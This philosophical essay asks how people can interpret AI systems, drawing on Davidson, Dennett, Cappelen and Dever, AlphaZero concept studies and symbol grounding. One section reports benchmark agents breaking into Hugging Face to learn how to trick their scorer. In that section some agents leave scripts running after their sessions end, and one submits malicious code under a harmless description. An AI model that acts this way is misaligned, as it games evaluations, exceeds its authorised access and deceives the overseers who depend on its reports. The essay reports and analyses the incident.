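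Charity can hide real differences. If an interpreter only wanted the blind people who called polar bears black to be right, she might decide that they used "black" to mean white. In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed a principle of humanity instead, under which the interpreter looks for beliefs and desires that fit together understandably, whether or not the beliefs are true. Under this principle, the blind people were wrong about the bears but had a sensible reason, since black absorbs heat. Davidson also accepted that a good interpretation should attribute errors we can explain, so the two principles are closer in practice than they sound.

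Language models accept a very large number of the sentences that people accept, so shared beliefs are not an obvious obstacle to interpreting them. But charity can mislead an interpreter who applies it to one sentence at a time, because it would then favour believing GPT-3's report of pandemic anxiety. Once she considers everything else she knows about GPT-3, including how it came to produce such sentences, charity no longer favours taking the report literally.

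### Triangulation on a common cause

An interpreter applying charity also needs a way to decide which cause a sentence is about. When Kurt sees a rabbit and says so, the rabbit caused his remark, but so did the light that reached his eyes and the activity in his retinas. In later essays, Davidson argued that two people can settle this by what he called triangulation, in which both respond to the rabbit and each notices the other's response. Different light reaches Kurt's eyes and the interpreter's, but the rabbit is a cause their responses share.

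Williams uses the same triangle, with an adult, a child and an object at its corners, to explain how a child learns her first words. When the child hears "ball", she can't tell from the label alone whether it means this ball, all balls or something red. She learns this from how the adult goes on using the word in the activities they share.

Triangulation is the best support so far for the second premise. If two systems never responded to the same thing, their responses would have no common cause to triangulate on. If one of them grouped rabbits with thunder and the other grouped them with hares, their responses would share a cause too rarely to be useful. But these requirements are modest. The two systems can detect the common cause through different senses, so a person and a bat could triangulate on a wall. They also need to agree only roughly about what counts as the same kind of thing,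 and image models agree with us that much about everyday categories.

Shared surroundings don't have to be physical. A programmer and a coding agent both respond to the same files and the same failed test. A user and a chatbot that takes only text share less, since both can respond directly to the text of the conversation but only the user can respond directly to rain. Davidson came to believe that a creature that had never triangulated with another would have no thoughts. This claim is more controversial, and an interpreter can use triangulation without accepting it.

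### A language that nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson argued that we can make no sense of a language that we could never translate. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If some speakers had concepts completely beyond ours, they would have a language with many true sentences, none of which we could ever translate.
2. To understand this possibility, we must understand what it would be for their sentences to be true.
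3. We understand what it is for sentences in another language to be true only by way of translation. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, where "snow is white" translates the German.
4. So we cannot understand what it would be for sentences to be true in a language that we could never translate.
5. So we cannot make sense of such a language, and have no grounds for calling anything that we could never translate a language.

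This argument could support the constitutive conclusion, but not for today's models, which produce English that people translate into other languages every day. It also depends heavily on the third premise. We may need a translation to say *when* a foreign sentence is true, but it is less clear that we need one to suppose it *is* true.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine, so they could never grasp Maxwell's equations or Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If no one else existed, a philosopher among them might use Davidson's reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that the idea of truths beyond their understanding makes no sense. Nagel thought that other beings might understand truths that are beyond us, as Maxwell's equations are beyond these people.

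Davidson could reply that the nine-year-olds would understand much of what ordinary adults said about food, dogs and the weather, which would give them good reason to think that the adults were also using language when they discussed Maxwell's equations. The children would then fail to understand only part of what the adults said, and Davidson's argument is strongest against the possibility of total failure. This reply works, but it makes his conclusion much less striking, because a speaker we understand on many subjects could still say things that no human could follow. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take this possibility seriously for AI systems.

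### Dennett's rational patterns

Dennett's method needs no translation. He distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it can detect, and what it ought to want, given its purposes. We then predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. Chess players take this stance when they play against a program.

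In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett answered the worry that beliefs exist only in the interpreter's mind by saying that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than listing every detail. A simplified version of his example is a strip of 1,000 squares in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, with ten squares the wrong colour. Listing the squares one by one takes 1,000 bits. If stating the rule takes 50 bits and giving the positions of the wrong squares takes 10 bits each, the whole description takes 150. The pattern is in the strip, even though it is imperfect, and someone who reads the squares one at a time could miss it. Dennett thought of beliefs and desires as patterns like this in behaviour. They let us predict a great deal from very little information, though some of the predictions will be wrong.

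Many philosophers object that this credits too many things with beliefs. A thermostat would believe that the room is too cold and want to warm it, and a lectern would believe that it is in the best possible place and want to stay there. Dennett had a good answer about the lectern, that attributing beliefs to it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict. He partly accepted that thermostats have beliefs, and thought that no sharp line separates them from systems with richer beliefs.

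In 1981, Ned Block described a harder case, a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length and looks up the next one. Its replies would fit the pattern of an intelligent speaker, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a jukebox. Dennett could point out that nobody could build such a machine, because the number of possible conversations is far too large. This makes the case irrelevant to most practical judgments, but it leaves open whether fitting the pattern is enough for intelligence in principle. LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the two programs for falling objects, showed on a small scale that similar results can come from very different processes. David Lewis's version of radical interpretation can take such differences into account, because it also uses facts about what is inside the speaker.

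In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein apply interpretationism, their name for the views of Dennett and Davidson, to language models. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour and that behaviour is complex enough. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals.

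One doubt is whether producing text is enough of an action to show beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models control robot arms, and that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with games such as the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. A GPT-3 model that had first responded to offers tended to make more generous ones when it later proposed the split. Coding agents are stronger evidence, because they break a large task into steps, run tests and change the plan when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a file contains an error and wants to fix it.

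Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for caution. A user sets an agent's goals, agents often start each session without memories, and their behaviour may reflect a patchwork of training and instructions more than a single set of desires. The first two reasons don't seem very strong, because an employee can want to finish a job her manager gave her, and someone with severe amnesia still has beliefs about the room she is in.

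Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a request can greatly change what a model does, so its behaviour is hard to explain by a fixed set of goals. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers, including the lies. Either proposal could be right, but Dennett's test of whether attributing beliefs and desires helps predict behaviour is a useful check on both. If "it wants to please the user" fits whatever the model does next, it predicts nothing and is no more useful than attributing desires to the lectern. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

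### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On the benchmark, each agent had to exploit one particular weakness in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark.

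Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they concluded that the agents instead mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted for one another. AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and labelled the motives they saw. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. They judged the first to be the main motive for about 60 agents and the second for about 30. Wijk and colleagues warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and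 that they did not have time to check the labels in detail.

The agents' apparently irrational behaviour makes sense if they had a false belief. Within hours of making contact with one another, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have got a perfect score by submitting it. Instead, they spent days on elaborate hacking. From reading the paper about ExploitGym, they had concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag and would fail them for calculating it, but OpenAI's version made no such check.

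Wijk and colleagues had to make several charitable assumptions to attribute this motive. They assumed that the words in the agents' reasoning had roughly their usual meanings, and that the reasoning mostly reflected what drove the agents' actions. They also assumed that the agents were consistent enough to act on their beliefs and desires, and were right about most other things, such as which flags were correct. The one large mistake they attributed to the agents was easy to understand, as Grandy's principle recommends.

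Some of the agents' actions support the same interpretation and depend less on what the agents said about their motives. Several agents set up scripts to send the others information about the scorer after the senders had submitted their work and stopped running. The scripts could have made the senders fail their own tasks, and the senders had nothing to gain from the results.

The investigators and the agents shared English, the benchmark paper, access to many of the same records and a rough sense of what counts as a reason for doing something, but not a body, a childhood or a human way of life. If what they shared is enough for interpretation, the second premise is true only if "enough in common" sets a low standard.

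Having more in common with a speaker may also cause problems. The AI analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues found that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and worried that their summaries might give an "overly charitable picture". In one case, an agent submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

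## Concepts that AI systems may have and humans lack

The motive that Wijk and colleagues attributed to OpenAI's agents was easy to put into English, because people also try to trick whoever marks their work. An AI system might have other concepts that no human language has a word for. Davidson argued that we can't make sense of a language nobody could translate, but a system we understand on most subjects could still have a few such concepts. If we had to share those concepts from the start to interpret the system, the second premise would be right and we couldn't interpret it. But if we could learn them, our lacking them at first would matter much less.

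### A cause with no name and a map nobody can read

Alien content is content that no existing human word or thought expresses. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) explain how an AI system could have such content by imagining a community where people are dying younger than before and nobody can work out why. Someone feeds a data-mining system the community's medical records, weather reports, crime reports, social media posts and traffic data. The system identifies one crucial factor and gives some examples: a few hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high air pressure.

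The factor may be a disease that nobody had noticed, and only need a name. But it may also cut across our categories, so that we couldn't say whether it was more like a disease, a kind of weather or a kind of violence. Even then, we would know that the system was sorting things by whether they have the factor, as we do with words like "infectious". We could study the system's examples until we could recognise new ones, or make do with the closest category we already have.

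Their other example lacks this starting point. A map-making system can redesign its methods to represent places better. It adopts projections and geometries that are less and less natural to us, mixes space, time and politics in a single layout, and uses symbols whose meaning depends on all the other symbols on the map. Eventually we can't read its maps or even recognise them as maps.

This example is harder to assess because much depends on what the maps are for. If a delivery robot used them and always found the right house, we would have good evidence that they represented streets, and we could begin to match marks on the map with the robot's turns. It would be hard to say why they counted as maps if nothing ever used them.

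Cappelen and Dever warn that a language model's English words may not have their English meanings, even though its output looks much easier to read. If a credit-scoring system prints "Lucie is high risk", "high risk" may stand for the system's own category rather than ours. That would be a problem for the bank, which wants an answer to its own question about Lucie.

In *AI and Alien Languages*, the philosopher Matti Eklund thinks that a strange category is not enough to make a language alien. He compares such categories to "grue", a word Nelson Goodman invented. Something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. If the date is 1 January 2050, an emerald someone sees today is grue because it is green, and a sapphire nobody sees until 2051 is grue because it is blue. The word's meaning is peculiar, but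 it works in a sentence just as "green" does.

Eklund reserves "alien" for languages with a different structure from ours. Such a language might not build sentences from names and predicates, or it might contain nothing that is true or false, only something like instructions for adjusting probabilities. He thinks such languages are possible, though he sees complications. He also points out that a speaker could use alien structures alongside familiar ones, so fluent English would not rule out the alien ones.

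"Grue" also shows that a concept can be foreign to us and still be easy to translate, since its definition takes one sentence. The data-mining system's factor would be a harder case if its definition took ten thousand clauses. A computer could apply such a definition to new cases for us, but no person could use it in their own reasoning.

### Bridging and integration

Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt a reply that followers of Quine and Davidson might make, that a patient interpreter can always produce some translation. The interpreter may see that a system is sorting things intelligently but find that none of her own categories match its groupings. Or she may be unable to begin, because radical interpretation works by attributing beliefs, desires, knowledge or rational action, and an AI system may have none of these.

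The worry about beliefs and desires applies better to a data-mining system than to today's coding agents, whose plans and mistakes are fairly easy to describe in those terms. The worry about categories is more serious, but it only shows that the interpreter has no matching category yet. Cappelen and Dever themselves think we could still communicate with such a system, or do something close to it.

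One way would be what they call bridging, finding something we can already say that corresponds to the alien content but doesn't mean quite the same thing. Sometimes a similar content is good enough. At other times ours may cover only part of the alien content, as a description of a painting conveys some of what the painting shows.

In harder cases, we can look for a content of ours that serves the same purpose. "Ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, so it is neither true nor false, whereas "I am in pain" is a statement. A listener whose language had no words like "ouch" could treat each "ouch" as a report of pain and understand most of what mattered. She would still get some things wrong, and might, for example, ask the speaker how he knew he was in pain.

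Bridging therefore depends on knowing what job a content does. Philosophers usually mention jobs such as explaining a person's actions or changing other people's beliefs. Cappelen and Dever think we need a less human-centered list before we can apply the method to AI systems. For the data-mining system the job seems clear, since its reports are supposed to tell people what is shortening their lives. We could translate "these birds have the factor" as "something about these birds is bad for people's health". This translation would be useful to the health department, but it leaves out what the birds have in common with the air pressure, which is what we didn't know.

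Integration is more ambitious, because it means acquiring the alien content ourselves. Cappelen and Dever consider semantic deference too easy a way to do this. In semantic deference, we coin a word such as "gloobish" and stipulate that it means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". Someone who knew no Greek could similarly declare that "iliadic" means whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means, and she would know no more about Achilles than before.

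We would be in the same position with "gloobish". We could call the birds gloobish only after looking at the red light. We couldn't tell whether another flock was gloobish, or predict what would happen if the birds left.

We want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, with the machine only determining which feature that is. Cappelen and Dever call this metasemantic deference. Ordinary words often work this way. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they still mean elms when they say "elm", because they defer to people who can. It is less clear that we can defer to a machine, because deferring to someone may involve thinking that she knows more about the subject, and a data-mining system may not know anything. So even if people pick up words from one another by deference, they may need another way to pick them up from a machine.

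The elm example suggests that someone can mean elms by "elm" while knowing almost nothing about them. An interpreter of a machine's concept should also be able to recognise new cases of it and predict what the machine will do with them. Researchers have used chess to test whether people can learn to do this.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many concepts familiar to human players can nevertheless be read accurately from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players don't have.

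To choose a move, AlphaZero's neural network suggests promising moves and judges positions, while a search program explores where those moves might lead. This leaves a record of the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and of lines that it considered and judged worse. The researchers assumed that a concept behind the preferred line would correspond to a vector $v$, and that multiplying $v$ with the network's activations would show how strongly the concept was present. They then looked for a vector that satisfied

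$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\;\geq\; v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every step } t,$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the better and the worse line. For example, if White's pieces become more active in the preferred line than in the worse one, $v$ might represent piece activity. For a plan that aims to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way. The researchers also favoured vectors with few non-zero entries, to keep out anything irrelevant.

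They chose positions from games in which two strong versions of AlphaZero, one slightly better than the other, disagreed about the best move. These positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late. The search still produced many vectors that represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the researchers applied two filters.

The first test was whether another network could learn the concept. They collected positions that illustrated it and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full-strength version in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this earlier version, the student, on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's positions got better at it faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the improvement didn't come only from having a stronger teacher. This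 test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's own games and grandmasters' games through the network and compared how well each set of activations could reconstruct each concept's vector. They kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both filters.

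This is a reasonable measure of novelty, but it compares players' games rather than what they know. A grandmaster may know an idea and never play it because it takes too long to calculate or seems too risky under time pressure. Human players also choose moves to exploit a tired or weaker opponent, as Schut and colleagues note, whereas AlphaZero's training rewarded playing well against a copy of itself.

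Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved about four puzzles per concept unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved about four new puzzles per concept. The researchers never named or described the concepts, so the players had only the examples to learn from. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

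| Player | Before studying AlphaZero's solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The fourth player's final score is uncertain. The published version gives 7 out of 15 (47%) but lists an improvement of 6 percentage points, which fits the 44% in the 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. Either way, all four players improved, and together they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to almost half. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

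Three extra puzzles is a small gain, and a player could make it just by getting an easier set the second time. The study also had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the players learned about the particular concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player may simply realise that the answer tends to be a quiet, odd-looking move and start searching for those. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level look for surprising moves anyway. A fairer test would give other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then the same final puzzles.

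This uncertainty matters less for interpretation than for chess. A player who hasn't learned the 13 concepts, but has learned that AlphaZero tends to play quiet moves and puts little weight on losing material, can still predict its play better than before.

In the first puzzle for one of the concepts, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5 instead, then retreated it to e3 after a black pawn advanced to h6 to attack it. This detour slightly weakened Black's king, though it looks like a waste of time. In one continuation, White then gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which most players would consider a bad trade. White stands better after this trade only because the pawn is on h6, and would otherwise be lost.

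In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moved its queen to d2, preparing a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". The player's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

The ideas in these plans are familiar. Players have long provoked weaknesses and sacrificed queens, and any of them could follow the explanation above. The unfamiliar part is when AlphaZero uses these ideas. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common, or why AlphaZero should treat them as a single concept. They tried to find out by mapping how the concept relates to ones people have already named, and found links with gaining space and recapturing pieces. This mapping is bridging in Cappelen and Dever's sense. Teaching players with the puzzles is an attempt at integration, since the players learned from examples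 without any translation.

If the players' gains are real, the second premise should be weakened to say at most that interpretation requires people to be able to learn a system's concepts. The grandmasters didn't share these concepts with AlphaZero when they started, and they improved at applying them in a study that gave each player only a few dozen puzzles. The experiment provides little evidence about concepts that people can't learn, because the researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn quickly from examples.

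### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's ideas without words for them, but a coach who wanted to discuss those ideas with a student would soon need some. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words to understand AI in general. They assume that human and machine concepts differ, even where the two seem to match, and they treat understanding a machine as a communication problem. People coin words to communicate new concepts, as they did with "doomscrolling".

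Using an existing word for a machine's concept encourages people to see their own concept in the machine. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather call what it responds to "sentiment$_M$", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. A new word is also easier to combine with other words than a long description is. If English speakers had to describe a house whenever they mentioned one, they would be unlikely to come up with "houseboat".

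They reply to four objections:

- Models' concepts may converge with ours as the models grow. The reply is that adversarial examples will probably persist, and that systems with superhuman abilities will have more concepts we lack.
- Existing words may be enough, if we use enough of them. The reply is that a long description is possible but too cumbersome to think and talk with.
- A complete map of a model's features and circuits might explain everything it does. The reply is that this won't work for large models, and that having the full wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* hasn't given biologists a real understanding of the worm.
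- The best explanation might be the most exact one, with no abstraction at all. The reply is that nobody would explain a model by describing the atoms in its chips, so some abstraction is always needed.

If the reply about existing words is right that any machine concept can be described in ordinary English, then we *can* understand AI using our existing vocabulary, contrary to the title. New words would just make it easier, which is still a good reason to want them. On convergence, models agree with each other on rough categories but much less on fine distinctions, which suggests that growth alone won't close the gap soon. A new word also doesn't bring understanding by itself, as Hewitt and colleagues accept. They think it has to refer to something just beyond what people already grasp, which is why AlphaZero's ideas were better suited to world champions than to beginners.

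In October 2025, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the idea on a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They gave the model a made-up word by adding one new vector to its list of tokens, then trained only that vector on 2,100 examples. Each example contained a question, a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", and a response with the property they wanted. One word stood for single-sentence answers, and others stood for answers that flattered the user or were wrong.

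Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the word for single-sentence answers reduced this to about two. Across seven such words, the model moved an average of 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples.

The researchers then asked Gemma what the new words meant, although they had never trained it on any definitions. It said the word for wrong answers indicated answers that lacked completeness, coherence or meaning, and called them "a digital shrug". To check such descriptions, the researchers put them into the request in place of the new word and measured whether the model behaved in the same way. The longer descriptions worked 83% as well as the training examples on average, but only 32% as well for a word that made the model say "like" more often. A model can therefore follow a word that it can't explain well.

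When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma included "lack" among its suggestions. Although "lack" seemed unrelated to brevity, asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. For example, when asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, then told the reader to repeat. The same phrase cut the median response of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

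Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it means something like "brief" to the models and not to people. The label may be a little strong, since a person given the same odd request might also guess that something should be missing from her answer and leave out the details. But the case supports Cappelen and Dever's warning about a machine using our words in its own way. An interpreter who relied on a dictionary could easily misread "lack" in a model's notes. She could also correct her mistake as the researchers did, by using the word and seeing what happened.

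Brevity is a familiar human concept, even if using the word "lack" for it is alien to us. The researchers chose most of their concepts themselves, so people already understood them. The most foreign concept was that of responses to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. We can define the new word for it in English, but this is like defining "gloobish" as whatever makes the red light flash, because someone who knows the definition still can't pick out the right responses. Gemma did learn to produce such responses from examples, so here the new word helped one model acquire another model's concept without helping any human acquire it.

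Models also have trouble with new human words. According to *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues found that machine translation quality nearly halved on average when one word in a sentence was replaced by a recently coined word with nearly the same meaning. Yet nobody would conclude from this that the new words expressed thoughts that models could never have.

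### Digesting mathematics found by AI

Mathematicians have more practice than anyone else at making sense of ideas from machines, because in 2026 AI systems solved several problems that people had failed to solve for decades. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps. These maps take in a few complex numbers and return the same number of new ones, using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a map never sends two nearby inputs to the same output, it never sends any two inputs to the same output, and another polynomial map can undo it.

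In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a map in three dimensions for which this is false. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work that led to the map. They checked it with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. If we write $u$ for $1+xy$, the map is

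$$F(x,y,z)=\big(u^3z+y^2u(3u+1),\;\; y+3xu^2z+3xy^2(3u+1),\;\; 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\big).$$

Anyone can confirm by hand that the map sends three different points, $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$, to the same point. It takes only a little longer to confirm that the map is invertible near every point. But the formula doesn't show why it works. More than a thousand coefficients have to cancel out, which looks like an extraordinary coincidence.

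The day after the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Others had already found a geometric explanation, and he reworked it to use simpler tools and as few coincidences as possible. The main idea is one that a school pupil could follow. Multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, and the result is a cubic. Three different pairs give the same cubic:

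$$(x-1)(x^2-5x+6)=(x-2)(x^2-4x+3)=(x-3)(x^2-3x+2).$$

Someone who sees only the cubic can't tell which pair it came from, so multiplication isn't invertible overall. But suppose she knows that the linear factor was close to $x-1$. If the cubic changes very slightly, its roots move very slightly, and the linear factor must be the one whose root is still near 1. Multiplication is therefore invertible near each pair, as long as the linear and quadratic factors don't share a root. (The factors could also be rescaled, by doubling one and halving the other, and Tao adds a condition that prevents this.)

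That is almost a counterexample, but the pairs form a curved space with too many dimensions, and the conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao therefore takes a three-dimensional slice of the curved space. For one kind of slice, a polynomial change of coordinates turns the slice into ordinary three-dimensional space. He proves this by calculation but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

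Nothing in his account requires a concept that mathematicians lacked before July 2026. The condition that keeps the factors' roots apart uses the resultant, a standard tool from algebra. People had not thought to combine these concepts for this purpose. In much the same way, AlphaZero moved its bishop to a familiar square by an unfamiliar route.

People can also differ about how much they have understood. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen looked instead for simple properties that would explain the formula directly. They could explain which combinations of variables appear in it, but not the numbers in front of them. In Tao's construction, the calculation produces those numbers, so they no longer look arbitrary, but it doesn't fully explain why that slice works.

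In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to the blogger vzocca, in *A Discovery by Accident?*, this proof also used only existing techniques, and the mathematicians who wrote it up supplied a stronger form of one of them.

Both results look like new uses of familiar concepts, but the line between a new use and a new concept isn't very sharp, because mathematicians usually define new concepts in terms of old ones. The resultant, for example, is a particular combination of two polynomials' coefficients, and it has a name because people kept finding uses for it. If the trick behind the Jacobian counterexample turns out to solve other problems, mathematicians will probably name it too and teach it as a concept. Mathematics is also an unlikely place to find anything like the map-maker's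 unreadable maps, because a proof counts only if it is in a language that mathematicians or their checking programs already accept.

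## Whether a system without human senses can think about the world

The counterexample that Claude Fable helped to find is about polynomials, which nobody can see or touch, so sight would have been little help in finding it. But people can see and feel rain. The constitutive conclusion, that a system can't think about the world without the right senses, needs an extra premise. Cheryl Chen offers one version of that premise when she says that understanding "It's raining" requires being embedded in the world.

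The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, puts the case against language models like this:

1. Language models have no senses.
2. Thinking requires senses.
3. So language models do not think.

Models that take in pictures and sound have something like senses, so the argument that thinking about the world requires senses applies to them only if "senses" means human senses. That requirement would be too strict, because a bat chasing a moth has some internal state that is about the moth, even though it finds the moth by echo. It is harder to say whether a system with no senses at all could think about the world, and a model that takes only text may be such a system.

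### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the shapes in the rule book, copies out the characters it specifies, and passes them back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he doesn't understand any Chinese.

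He later condensed the argument:

1. Programs are formal, which means that they process symbols only by their shape.
2. Minds have content, because thoughts are about things.
3. Form alone is not enough for content.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Searle meant the room to make the third premise obvious. According to what he called the robot reply, he understands nothing because the room has no contact with the world. On this view, if we put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, its symbol for "hamburger" will have some connection with hamburgers.

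Searle answered that this reply gives up the idea that processing symbols is enough for understanding, since it adds a connection with the outside world. He also imagined moving the room, with himself inside, into the robot's head. Some of the characters that reach him now come from the camera, and some that he passes out move the robot's legs. He doesn't know this, and he still learns no Chinese.

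Searle is right that the robot reply gives something up, but this only matters to people who thought a program was enough by itself. His story about sitting inside the robot's head assumes that if he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in the robot does. Critics say that he is only one part of the system, and that nobody expects a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain to understand Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that there would be no system apart from him. A critic can still say that his head would then contain two separate sets of abilities and that he could report only on the English one, and the debate has not moved past this point for decades.

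In *Language writ large*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2025) accepts Searle's Chinese room argument but not its extension to a robot. A computation is the same whoever carries it out, so Searle can run any program himself. But seeing and moving are not just computations. Searle in the robot's head doesn't do what the camera and motors do, so his failure to understand doesn't show that the whole robot fails to understand.

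Even if Searle is right, the Chinese Room doesn't support the premise that thinking about the world requires human senses. He thought that a robot with cameras would understand no more than a computer without them, because understanding requires something with the causal powers of a brain. By that reasoning, a program with perfect human senses wouldn't understand either.

### Harnad's dictionary

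Harnad thinks that senses matter. In 1990 he asked whether someone who knew no language could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition would consist of other words she didn't know, so she would go from one definition to the next without finding out what any word referred to. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is the connection between a symbol or state and the thing in the world it is about.

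His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A definition helps a system only if the system already knows what some of the words in it refer to.
2. So the system must have learned what some words refer to without using definitions.
3. It can do this only by perceiving things and acting on them.
4. A model trained only on text has never perceived or acted on anything.
5. So its words mean nothing to it.

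Harnad thinks we can talk about things we haven't perceived. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". He calls this indirect grounding, and thinks it always depends on words that somebody has grounded directly.

*Language writ large* is a conversation between Harnad and GPT-4 about how GPT-4 can do so well without understanding. Harnad restricts the grounding problem to words that have something to refer to, like "cat". We can't point to an "if", and the rules for using it may be all there is to know about it. The problem still applies to at least 95% of the vocabulary. He suggests that language itself helps GPT-4 do well at the scale of its training text, partly because the structure of sentences resembles the structure of the situations they describe.

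He also distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. A system passes the ordinary version if it converses like a person. To pass the stronger one, it must also deal with the objects it talks about as a person would, which requires a robot body. He thinks it feels like something to understand a sentence, and a robot that passed the stronger test might still lack that feeling. He admits that nobody knows why the robot would need it.

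The third step of the argument is the weak one. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that linking the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog only connects one internal state with another. We still have to explain how the image comes to be about dogs. Harnad could say that real dogs caused the image. But then the causal link is what makes the image about dogs, and having senses is just one way to get such a link.

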